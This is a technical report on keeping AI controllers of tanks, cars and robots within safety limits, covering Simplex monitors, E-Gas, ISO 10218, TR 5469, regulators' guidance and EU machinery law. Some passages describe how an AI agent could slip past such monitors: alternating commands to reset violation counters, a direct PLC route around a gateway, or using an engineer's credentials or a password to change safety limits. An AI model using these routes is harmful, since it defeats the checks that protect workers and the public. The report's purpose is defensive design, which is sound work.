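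Observation is a particular problem for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting such models inside a Simplex design, so that a model controls the machine only while the monitor's checks justify it. But if the vision system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, the monitor may apply its checks correctly to an inaccurate description. They also warn that thresholds found by testing provide empirical evidence, not guarantees. A monitor can therefore give much firmer assurances about a robot's joint speeds, which it can measure directly, than about the robot's distance from a child whom a camera has to recognise.

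A machine can stay within its safety limits and still be unstable. The tank's level could stay below 100 percent while the agent and the monitor drove it up and down indefinitely. Even two controllers that are each stable can make a machine unstable if something switches between them too often, and a language model that selects operating modes might switch that often. Du and Chan treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance to a fast conventional controller. If the disturbance is bounded and the controller can tolerate it, the machine should stay within a region whose size depends on the mistakes and on the time between calls to the model. They present this as a design template rather than a theorem, and they call the shortage of stability proofs the field's central open problem. The large safe region in the 2026 design with several fallback controllers may prevent chatter without hysteresis,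 but this still needs testing.

A gate that only accepts or refuses a language model's commands does not provide runtime assurance, because it cannot close a valve that is already open. Misra and colleagues say that ADMITBench borrows Simplex's separation of proposer and judge but not its formal guarantees.

### Where the monitor can run

Sha and colleagues gave the safety software and the application separate areas of memory, and suggested giving the safety software priority on the processor so that a runaway program could not delay it. They also routed all of the application's outside communication through the safety software. A monitor inside ordinary agent software usually has none of these protections. It may crash along with the agent, or another program may delay it for several seconds, which breaks the assumption of bounded delay. An agent with its own connection to the PLC can also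 bypass the monitor, contrary to the assumption that it has no other route.

A monitor at the gateway keeps working if the agent crashes, but it still depends on the network to read the level and to order the valve closed. If the network fails while the valve is open, the monitor cannot close it. A watchdog in the PLC can close the inlet instead, but the threshold must then allow for the watchdog's waiting time. If the PLC waits 4 seconds after the last message, the threshold can be at most 100 − 2 × (4 + 3) = 86 percent.

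The PLC reads its own inputs in a fixed cycle, so it is a natural place to check a simple threshold or the one-variable barrier. It may not have enough computing power to simulate a complex machine. A monitor there would also share a processor with the ordinary control program, so one firmware fault could stop both.

Running the decision module on a separate processor removes that shared fault. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* recommends dedicated hardware for the module, and Bak (2009) designed hardware and software together for this purpose in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*. The separation also helps against attackers. Sha and colleagues demonstrated a three-computer system in which someone with full administrator rights on one computer could not degrade the control. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) adapted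 Simplex to defend against malware such as Stuxnet, a worm that attacked industrial control systems. But a separate processor will still compute the wrong answer if it reads the same stuck level sensor.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

The tank can be left with its inlet closed for hours, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it moving. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft that can fall back on flying in a safe circle and spacecraft that can fall back on a safe orbit. A plan that ends in such a loop is safe for as long as the fuel lasts and the airspace stays clear.

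The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter uses a brief manoeuvre as its fallback, rolling the wings level and pulling up. It predicts where this manoeuvre would take the aircraft and acts when the predicted path, with a safety margin, meets the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under 10 seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot, but an AI flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 used for research, needs a fallback for the same reason.

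The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system does not act when a supporting subsystem has failed, because a faulty navigation sensor might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Engineers therefore measured when pilots themselves would pull up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

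A recovery can also endanger the aircraft. *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller* lists two risks, stall (when the wings lose lift) and structural damage from hard manoeuvres. The monitor must hand over control while the aircraft still has the speed and height to recover without either.

Walking robots face a similar problem on every step. Engineers often approximate a walking robot as an inverted pendulum. To stop without another step, the robot must be able to press on the ground at least v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its forward speed, z the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 metres per second, with a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, that distance is about 15 centimetres. If its foot reaches only 10 centimetres ahead, the robot has to step again before it can stand still, and the monitor must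 ensure there is somewhere to put the foot. The fallback should run on the robot itself, since a lost radio link may be the reason for stopping.

The same problem can arise when a factory machine is in the middle of a task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks, and that a plant may withdraw an AI's permission to act when nothing is wrong with the machine. A robot arm that is tipping a hot container, for example, should probably set it upright before halting. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve exit states in advance, then test the machine by withdrawing the AI's authority at random moments and comparing what the machine does with the approved plan.

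## How process plants, cars and collaborative robots separate control from protection

Process plants, cars and robots used versions of this monitor-and-override design long before anyone wanted to put an AI in control.

Much of this work rests on IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. Process plants follow IEC 61511, which applies it to refineries and chemical works. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which adapts it for road vehicles. Robot makers follow ISO 10218, which grades safety functions on the IEC 61508 scale or on a similar scale for machinery. These standards reflect decades of experience with stuck valves, broken wires and failed chips. They are weaker evidence about controllers that behave like language models, because that experience included no such controllers.

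### From the level sensor to the overflow pipe

Suppose the mixing tank now holds a flammable solvent and has the full set of protections. The ordinary control system reads a level sensor, and its PLC stops the inflow at 90 percent. If the level reaches 92 percent, an alarm sounds and an operator can shut the inlet from the control room. The level rises one percentage point every 20 seconds, so the operator has a minute before it reaches 95 percent.

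When the level reaches 95 percent, the safety instrumented system acts automatically. Its own level sensor signals a safety PLC over its own wiring. The PLC cuts the current to a second valve in the inlet pipe, and a spring closes that valve. If the level still rises, the solvent runs through an overflow pipe into a basin. A pressurised vessel would instead have a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure inside pushes it open. Neither the overflow pipe nor the relief valve needs electricity or software, but both only send the release somewhere less harmful.

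IEC 61511 grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 1, a function that rarely has to act fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed, and each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of 10.

### What a plant may share

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), an industry group's guidance for plant owners, applies the separation rule to sensors, valves, wiring and the safety PLC. It also lists IEC 61511's reasons for the rule. Separation reduces common-mode failures and makes the safety system easier to validate and secure. Engineers also change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the protection.

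In another Kenexis podcast, Marszal says the standard weakens the separation requirement almost as soon as it introduces it. A plant that does not qualify its control system as safety equipment must keep the safety system separate, but only as far as the safety system's integrity requires. A language model would be hard to qualify this way, so an AI controller would fall under the separation requirement.

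According to Kenexis, the standard does prohibit sharing any component whose failure would both start the hazardous event and stop the safety system from acting. The tank's level sensor would be such a component if the control and safety systems both used it. Suppose the sensor sticks at a low reading once in 50 years. Ignoring other protections, this would cause an overfill about once in 5,000 years if a separate safety system failed 1 time in 100, but once in 50 years if the two systems shared the sensor.

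Even where control and safety systems can legally share a device, exida, a functional safety consultancy, warns that the device's failure usually places a demand on the safety system and weakens it at the same time.

The control and safety systems may be allowed to share a valve for protection against one accident but not another. If the tank starts to overfill because the pump on its outlet has failed, the safety PLC can shut the ordinary inlet valve, provided it can cut the valve's power without going through the control system. If the tank overfills because that valve has stuck open, the safety PLC cannot use it to stop the flow. Marszal says that in fired heaters, where such sharing is common, the shared valve must meet the highest SIL of any function that uses it.

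### Products that combine control and safety

Manufacturers increasingly sell control and safety as one product. The 61508 Association distinguishes four designs:

| Design | Control and safety logic | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate controllers, often from different suppliers | Nothing |
| Interfaced | Separate controllers | A simple data link |
| Integrated | Separate controllers | A network, and in some products the engineering workstation |
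| Common | One controller, sometimes with separate processors | The controller, usually the workstation, and sometimes the rack |

In 2017, integrated designs were spreading, but "common" designs were still rare. Vendors defend both designs with different hardware or software for control and protection, separate processors, and a technique called the black channel. With this technique, each safety message carries a sequence number, a checksum and a time limit, so the receiving controller can detect a lost, altered or late message even if the network is unreliable. A network fault then shuts the valve unnecessarily instead of leaving it open.

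All four designs can be certified under IEC 61508, but product certification does not cover the people who configure the product. With a single product, the same engineer may well program both the control limit and the safety limit. The 61508 Association therefore recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures for control and safety. It considers independence harder to demonstrate in a common controller, where both programs may run on one processor.

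The shared workstation is probably the weakest point once plants start using AI tools. An agent that drafts control logic, like the one Siemens has announced, would run on or near the computer that also holds the safety program. The 61508 Association says access protection on such workstations prevents inadvertent changes to the safety system. This protects against an engineer opening the wrong file, but an agent logged in with the engineer's full permissions could get past it. A plant with an integrated product can still avoid the problem by buying a second workstation for the safety system.

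### A torque command in a car

Modern cars have no cable from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the flap that lets air into a petrol engine. A computer reads the pedal and drives a motor that moves the flap, so a fault in that computer could make the car accelerate by itself. The usual protection is a design called E-Gas, which a working group of the German car industry standardised. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) dates its use in such systems to the 1990s. E-Gas has three levels: function, function monitoring and controller monitoring.

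Suppose the pedal position calls for 100 newton-metres of torque, but a bug makes the engine produce 180. The bug is in the function level, which turns the pedal signal into commands for throttle, fuel and ignition, and this level may detect nothing wrong. The function monitoring level separately calculates the maximum torque allowed for that pedal position, say 120 newton-metres. It then estimates the actual torque from measurements such as air flow and engine speed, and finds that 180 is too high.

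If the excess lasts, the monitor limits the engine's air. Gruenter (2011), in *Safety concept in electronic throttle control of internal combustion engine controllers*, a Porsche patent, puts the normal delay at about half a second. A sample safety requirement in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) allows the engine's speed to exceed the demanded speed by more than 10 percent for at most 500 milliseconds when the pedal or throttle signals are implausible. A car that accelerated by itself at 3 metres per second squared would gain 5.4 kilometres per hour in half a second, which most drivers could correct.

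If the processor is faulty, its monitoring program could be wrong too. The controller monitoring level therefore includes a separate chip that regularly sends the processor test questions. If the answers are wrong or late, the chip cuts power to the throttle motor, and a spring returns the flap to a nearly closed position. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an account of the design by the engineer nvdungx, reports that the E-Gas guidelines call for a simple, robust monitor and a test of the shut-off paths in every driving cycle. In a car driven daily, a fault in a shut-off path would stay hidden for about a day, compared with up to a year for a plant valve tested annually.

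### A monitor that missed the fault for a minute

Even a simple comparison can fail because of how it interacts with other software. Gruenter reports trials in which the engine produced too much torque while traction control, which stops the wheels from spinning, was active. Traction control repeatedly cut the torque for brief periods, and in extreme cases the monitor took more than a minute to limit the air supply, instead of half a second.

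The likely reason is that each brief dip cleared the monitor's record of the fault. Gruenter's remedy is a counter that rises while the torque is too high and falls by a set amount, instead of resetting to zero, when the torque is acceptable. Suppose the monitor checks every 10 milliseconds, adds or subtracts one each time and acts when the count reaches 50. A constant fault triggers it after 500 milliseconds. If traction control makes every sixth reading acceptable, the counter gains four points in six checks and reaches 50 after 740 milliseconds. A counter that reset to zero would never get past 5. In Gruenter's trials, the new method took 700 to 800 milliseconds.

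A check on an AI's commands could have the same weakness. If a gateway acts only after several violations in a row, an agent that alternates dangerous and harmless commands could keep resetting the count, even without intending to evade the check.

### How much of the car's monitor is independent

The function and its monitor can run on the same processor or on separate ones. *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, a Bosch patent, puts three separate program levels in one microcomputer, which avoids the cost and complexity of a second. Gruenter allows one processor or two. *Monitoring Concept in a Control Device* (2012) describes a monitoring computer that is physically independent of the function computer and has two independent monitoring units.

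Newer chips offer a middle option in lockstep cores, which run the same instructions while a circuit compares their results. Gravagnone (2025), in *Functional Safety Analysis and Embedded Safety Mechanisms Implementation*, describes E-Gas on a processor with such cores. The comparison can catch a fault that affects one core, but if the program contains a wrong torque limit, both cores will calculate the same wrong answer. Großmann and colleagues examine whether safety-certified processors could replace the three levels. A certified processor would handle hardware faults, but something would still have to compare the torque with the driver's request.

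The response to a fault also has to be safe while the car is moving. Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2019) analysed hybrid cars for the US road safety agency in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*. They gave the highest risk rating to both unwanted acceleration and sudden loss of power, because a car that stalls in fast traffic may be hit from behind. A monitor that always cut the engine to stop unwanted acceleration would therefore create an equally serious hazard.

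Their example safe states therefore restrict the car in steps. If one of two pedal sensors fails, the car may still deliver its full torque but builds it up more slowly. If both fail, it may drive at a low, limited speed without using the pedal. It shuts off torque completely only when no milder response will work. In each case the car warns the driver.

### Splitting a requirement in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 rates hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. A rating of QM, for "quality management", means ordinary development methods are enough. The rating depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how easily people could avoid the harm.

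Becker and colleagues apply this to unwanted acceleration at high speed in heavy traffic. The situation is common, the injuries could be fatal, and the driver of a rear-wheel-drive car would struggle to control it, so the rating is D. They judge front-wheel-drive cars easier to control, which would lower the rating to C. If control were simple, the rating would be B. When an AI drives and nobody watches the road, no driver is ready to react, so some hazards may rise to D even if the engine has not changed.

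Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between independent elements, which is called ASIL decomposition. They can meet a D requirement with two elements developed to B, with one at C and one at A, or with one at D and the other at QM. The split between D and QM suits an AI best because the monitor meets the whole requirement and the AI has no safety rating. Decomposition eases the rules for development but doesn't change the limits on random hardware failures for the function as a whole.

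An element with a low rating must also not disturb one with a high rating. ISO 26262 calls this freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. A bug in the function level might overwrite the monitor's torque limit in memory, occupy the processor so that the monitor runs too late, or send the monitor corrupted data. Engineers guard against these faults with protected memory, reserved processor time and checks on messages. SAFE Consortium's *Requirement specification for a multi-class ECU concept* (2011) set out requirements for running functions with different ratings on one control unit without such interference.

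Decomposition requires independence, which is stricter because it also excludes shared causes of failure. Two programs in separate memory could still fail together if the supply voltage drops. Becker and colleagues therefore require that a failure in the power supply or communication path of one redundant element not affect the other.

### When the torque request comes from an AI

E-Gas would work much as before if an AI replaced only the function level. The monitor would compare the engine's torque with the driver's pedal, regardless of how the AI chose the throttle position. dSPACE, which makes development equipment for carmakers, already sells a three-layer design based on E-Gas for prototype cars, including those used to test autonomous driving.

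If an AI replaces the driver, the monitor has no pedal to compare with. Other systems in the car, such as cruise control, already send torque requests to the engine. Under the E-Gas guidelines that nvdungx lists, the sender is responsible for the content of its request, while the engine controller checks that the message arrived intact and on time. If an AI asks for 150 newton-metres while a pedestrian is crossing, the engine can deliver exactly that torque without any level of E-Gas detecting a fault.

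Sensors and software that do not share the AI's mistakes therefore have to check its request against conditions on the road. The Mercedes-Benz CLA does this with a second driving stack that runs in parallel. E-Gas is still useful at a lower level because it detects when the engine does not do what the AI requested.

### The safety controller beside the robot

Suppose an AI chooses the movements of a robot arm that empties sacks of powder into the mixing tank. The AI's command goes to a motion controller, which works out the path of each joint and sends commands to the drives that power the motors. Meanwhile, a safety controller reads the light curtain, the stop buttons and the positions of the joints, and compares the arm's speed, position and force with stored limits. It does not plan any movement, so it can be far simpler than the AI or the motion controller.

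When someone crosses the light curtain, the safety controller signals the drives directly. The drives stop supplying the current that turns the motors, a function called safe torque off. The motion controller can keep sending movement commands, but the motors cannot produce torque. Joints that hold the arm up also need brakes, or gravity would pull the arm down.

A fast arm may travel further if its power is cut immediately than if its motors brake it. In many stops, the ordinary motion controller therefore brakes the arm before the drives remove torque. The safety controller times the stop and cuts the torque if the arm slows too little. A third kind of stop leaves the motors powered at standstill, and the safety controller cuts the torque only if the arm moves.

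### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

ISO published a thorough revision of its robot safety standard in February 2025. The European Union listed the revised standard as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on the ISO robotics committee. A manufacturer that follows it can now presume its robot meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

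The old edition set one level for nearly all robot safety functions. The new one gives most of them a default performance level (PL) of their own, on a scale from a to e that reflects the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. At PL d, that chance must be below one in a million, or about one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation. IBF Solutions gives these examples from the part of the standard on robot cells:

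| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous movement when someone presses a button | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous movement that a device such as a light curtain guards against | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop, typically when a technician lets go of a hand-held switch | PL d or SIL 2 |
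| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest level because it depends on a person noticing the danger and reaching the button. Designers therefore use it to supplement the automatic functions, never to replace them. A designer can depart from a default level only after a fuller risk assessment with more paperwork. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard form a separate class, for which PL b is usually enough.

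The new edition also adds a normal stop for the end of a shift, partly to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine work. The normal stop must not drop the load. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the part on robots themselves now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in the 2011 edition.

The earlier edition called for PL d with a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels. An emergency stop button, for example, has two contacts, each with its own wires, and two processors compare the signals. If one contact welds shut, the other still stops the robot, and the processors detect the fault because the signals differ. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* asks whether single-channel designs will now appear in robots too. A well-tested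 single channel can reach PL d, but if it fails between tests, there is no second channel to stop the robot.

### Limits on force, and on who may change them

Collaborative robots can work without fences if contact with them cannot injure anyone. The limits on contact force and pressure used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, and ISO 10218 now includes them. They distinguish contact that traps a part of the body, such as a hand against a table, from a knock that the person can move away from. Pressure is limited as well as force because the shape of the object matters. A force of 100 newtons produces 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a padded surface of 20 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre along a sharp edge of 0.1 square centimetres.

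An AI that picks up unfamiliar objects can make a robot arm dangerous without exceeding any limit in the arm's safety controller. The controller may measure the force correctly but be unable to detect whether the gripper is holding a sack or a knife. The risk assessment for the cell was based on certain tools and is valid only while the AI uses those.

The company that installs the robot chooses its force, speed and position limits. Robot makers commonly protect these settings with a password and calculate a checksum from them, a short code that changes if any setting does. A technician can write the code down after testing the cell and compare it later. The checksum doesn't prevent changes or show whether the limits were right to begin with. An agent that obtained the password could raise the arm's speed limit, and the new checksum would reveal this only if someone compared it with the recorded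 one.

The 2025 edition adds clauses on cybersecurity and on local and remote control, according to IDEC, a maker of safety components. They include a single point of control, which means only one source at a time can start the robot moving. When a technician steps into the cell and takes local control, an AI elsewhere on the network must not be able to start the arm.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

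Safe torque off is based on the assumption that a machine is safe without power, which fails for a humanoid robot because it collapses. If the robot weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, the fall releases roughly 500 joules. By comparison, a 10-kilogram load moving at the reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy.

No published ISO standard covers this hazard for industrial robots. The case for one, in a proposal carried by the British trade association MTA, was that robots with this hazard were already at work in facilities but were not addressed by the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) dates the start of work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. According to DIN's *prEN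 ISO 25785-1*, a project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026.

ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and experts were reviewing the text. It covers industrial robots on legs, wheels or other supports that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes robots that a person steers entirely and robots used outside workplaces, such as in homes. A second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs.

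A walking robot like the one Ding and colleagues tested relies on its balance software to stop without falling, so that software is part of the safety function. If the software is a trained neural network, protecting people from an AI depends on an AI, and the robot loses the separation between control and protection that works for a bolted-down arm. A maker could add a simple verified program that lowers the robot into a crouch, or a plant could keep people out of the area where the robot might fall. Keeping people out is easier to justify today, but it removes much of the reason for using a humanoid.

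### The three designs side by side

| | Process plant | Car with E-Gas | Collaborative robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | Safety function from any component whose failure would both start the accident and block it | Chip that questions the processor and can cut the throttle motor's power | Safety-rated monitoring and the means of removing torque |
| Often shared | Network, workstation, some valves | Processor, pedal sensors, throttle | Motors, drives, cabinet |
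| Usual reaction | Close a valve or stop a pump | Limit torque, and shut it off only as a last resort | Stop, then remove torque |
| Who may change the limits | Safety engineers, through a formal change procedure | The manufacturer | The installer or anyone with the password |

Of the three, the car shares the most hardware between control and protection. Its safety case is still strong because its maker tests one design thoroughly and then builds it many thousands of times. A process plant is usually one of a kind, and its engineers change it for decades. Physical separation saves them from having to prove again after each change that nothing in the control system can affect the protection. An AI whose behaviour changes with every update seems more like the plant than the car.

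All three designs could take an AI as the ordinary controller without new safety hardware, but each would need a new analysis. The plant would have to estimate how often the AI makes demands on the safety system, the carmaker would need something other than the pedal to judge a torque request by, and the robot's installer would have to consider every object the AI might pick up. Belliardi (2026), the secretary of the responsible IEC committee, gives the personal opinion in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* that AI in manufacturing must still meet the current functional safety standards. Belliardi also notes that the standards assume fixed roles, while agents can change theirs. The arm that empties sacks into the tank today might be asked to cut them open tomorrow, and its safety controller would still enforce the limits chosen for emptying them.

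## What standards and regulators say about AI and safety functions

The standards behind these three designs offer little help with AI. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. Newer texts fill part of the gap, but not all of them are binding. Two EU regulations are law for machines sold in Europe, while TR 5469, the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 and joint guidance from nine government agencies are only advice. The successor to TR 5469 was still a draft in spring 2026. A report on AI for the UK nuclear regulator is commissioned research and does not set rules.

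### Where the AI sits, and how well engineers can verify it

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its relation to the safety function and by how far engineers can verify the technology. It offers the scheme as an example, not a requirement. The last column of the table below applies the scheme's usage levels to the mixing tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | At the mixing tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network watches the liquid through a camera and shuts the inlet |
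| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for signs of wear in the float switch's signal |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A model drafts the safety PLC's shut-off logic |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automatic decisions | A model searches the safety documents for contradictions |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The agent opens the inlet, and its mistakes make the float switch act |
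| D | Stays outside and cannot affect the safety function | A model in the office analyses old batch records |

An AI that issues commands therefore matters to functional safety even when the safety system is entirely separate. TR 5469's example of an indirect effect is an AI that raises or lowers the rate of demands on a safety system, as the filling agent does. Level C also covers AI that provides extra protection on which the plant does not rely, which could include a guard model that reviews the agent's commands. If the plant counted that model's protection in its risk calculation, the model would presumably become part of a safety function and move to A1.

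The other half of the scheme sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only some of the necessary properties, but extra testing and analysis methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when TR 5469 was published. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software library that does a neural network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

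At Level D, existing safety concepts are enough for all three classes, and the AI may keep learning during operation. At every other level, the AI must finish learning before operation begins, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no recognised route.

A large language model probably belongs in Class III. If so, the filling agent has no recognised route at Level C, even though it is outside the safety function, so the plant would have to argue that it belongs at Level D. Level D calls for "sufficient" segregation and control of the AI's behaviour, and its definition gives a software sandbox as an example. A sandbox confines a program on a computer, but it does not stop a valid command from reaching a valve. The plant would also need to limit how often the agent can trip the float switch, perhaps with a gateway that locks the agent out after the first trip. It is uncertain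 whether an assessor would accept that as Level D.

### Switching to a backup or limiting the AI

TR 5469 favors designing a system to tolerate the AI's failures over relying only on a better AI. The two main ways it describes are a monitor that switches to a backup, as in Simplex, and a supervision function that limits the AI's output, like the command filters in runtime assurance. Its most useful material covers how these mechanisms can fall short.

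A monitor on the AI's inputs is meant to detect situations unlike those in the training data. Simple limits on each input are unlikely to find them. For example, a tank's level, temperature and inflow may each be ordinary even though the training data never contained that combination. A monitor on the outputs can also catch errors on familiar inputs by comparing each output with a known boundary or another model's output.

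The AI's confidence is an unreliable signal for switching, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor may itself use AI, but then its designers have to consider how independent it is of the AI it monitors.

Supervision has a different weakness. If the limits are too tight, they largely determine what the AI does. For example, a filter that kept the inlet pump between 95 and 100 percent of its normal speed would leave even a capable filling agent with almost nothing to decide.

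### The draft successor, and a specification for cars

The planned successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. As a technical specification, it will be able to set requirements, whereas a technical report only provides information. Part 3 contains examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a manufacturer would be unwise to design a product around its wording.

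Carmakers have had their own document on AI and safety since 2024. An earlier standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken wire or a bug that overwrites memory. Another, ISO 21448, deals with harm from a system that has no fault but performs too poorly for the situation. For example, a camera may work as built while the neural network that processes its images fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box.

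ISO/PAS 8800 adds a safety lifecycle for the AI itself. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI, specify its training and test data, and analyse its errors. They then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking that argument after the car is on the road. Much of the evidence concerns data, so a test set with too few pedestrians carrying boxes counts as a safety defect. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs.

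Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has published a white paper that applies the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle, written for road vehicles, to detecting people in industrial settings.

### Guidance for infrastructure operators

In December 2025 guidance, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies concluded that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because a model can invent a plausible but false response or reading. "Safety" here means functional safety, so the guidance applies to the decision to shut an overfilling tank's inlet.

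The warning is less clear about other kinds of AI. The agencies' list of AI uses at the PLC's level of the network includes small predictive models that help maintain a known safe state. A plant operator could reasonably conclude that the warning covers a language model but not every trained classifier.

For ordinary control, the agencies favour limiting AI that acts without a human in the loop, sending data one way or through a broker, and keeping conventional automation as a fallback. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, which would leave a plant worse off if the fallback also failed.

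The guidance does not specify the layer at which a plant should check an AI's commands. An operator could follow it with a gateway, a rule in the PLC or a person who approves each command, and some of these are much easier to bypass than others.

### Advice to the UK nuclear regulator

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes how an operator might justify using AI. The operator could argue that no output of the AI can cause harm, for example because a physical stop prevents a valve from opening too far. It could also argue that other equipment or people will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it creates.

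Physical limits alone would not justify using the AI. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. British operators have to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, so they would also need to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional controller.

Adelard sees little place for full autonomy, in which an AI plans actions across several connected systems. It expects such AI to be used only where the task has no safety significance or where external constraints limit what the AI can do, such as a sealed area around a robot or interlocks on valve positions in a cooling system. For most nuclear uses, it considers human approval of key decisions the most realistic arrangement. It expects that AI will not be an option for some highly critical functions.

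Adelard also raises a practical difficulty with human approval. If a conventional program could do the AI's job, the plant would probably have used it in the first place, so when a monitor rejects the AI's output, control often has to pass to a person. That person needs enough time and knowledge to take over, which is feasible when a tank takes 17 minutes to fill but not when a robot arm is about to hit someone.

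Even an AI with no connection to the controls can affect safety. Adelard gives the example of a diagnostic system that cannot trip the plant but may influence what an operator does. By that reasoning, a model that analyses batch records belongs at TR 5469's Level D only if nobody uses its findings to decide, say, how often to test the float switch.

### What EU law requires of machines

Manufacturers who sell machinery in the EU must follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the current directive. It permits AI in safety functions, but an independent notified body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Many presses and saws are on a less strict list, which lets makers assess their own products if they follow the relevant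 harmonised standards.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly evolves, but a maker might argue that one with fixed weights does not. The less strict list includes protective devices that detect people, so a camera with a fixed network might belong on that list and avoid compulsory outside assessment.

Other provisions restrict AI that only controls the machine. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. An AI of this kind that switched the robot arm from emptying sacks to cutting them open would probably take the arm outside its defined task. Losing power or a network connection must not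 create a hazard either.

A plant that connects an AI agent to a robot it already owns may take on the legal duties of a manufacturer. This can happen if the robot's manufacturer did not foresee the change, the change creates or increases a risk, and the plant then needs new protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system. Software changes count as well as hardware changes.

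The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" AI, which can include safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the direct scope of those duties. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows workplace risks, explains that a manufacturer should then need one assessment instead of two. The dates that matter are:

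| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies to new machines |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in the AI Act, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in other regulated products; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

The July amendment also redefines "safety component" to include AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker calls it, and to exclude AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance and has no bearing on safety. The agent that fills the tank automates a job, but an overfill of flammable solvent could injure someone. If an independent interlock prevents the overfill, the agent's supplier can argue more strongly that its failure endangers nobody. A hardware interlock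 might therefore reduce legal duties as well as risk, although these provisions do not apply yet.

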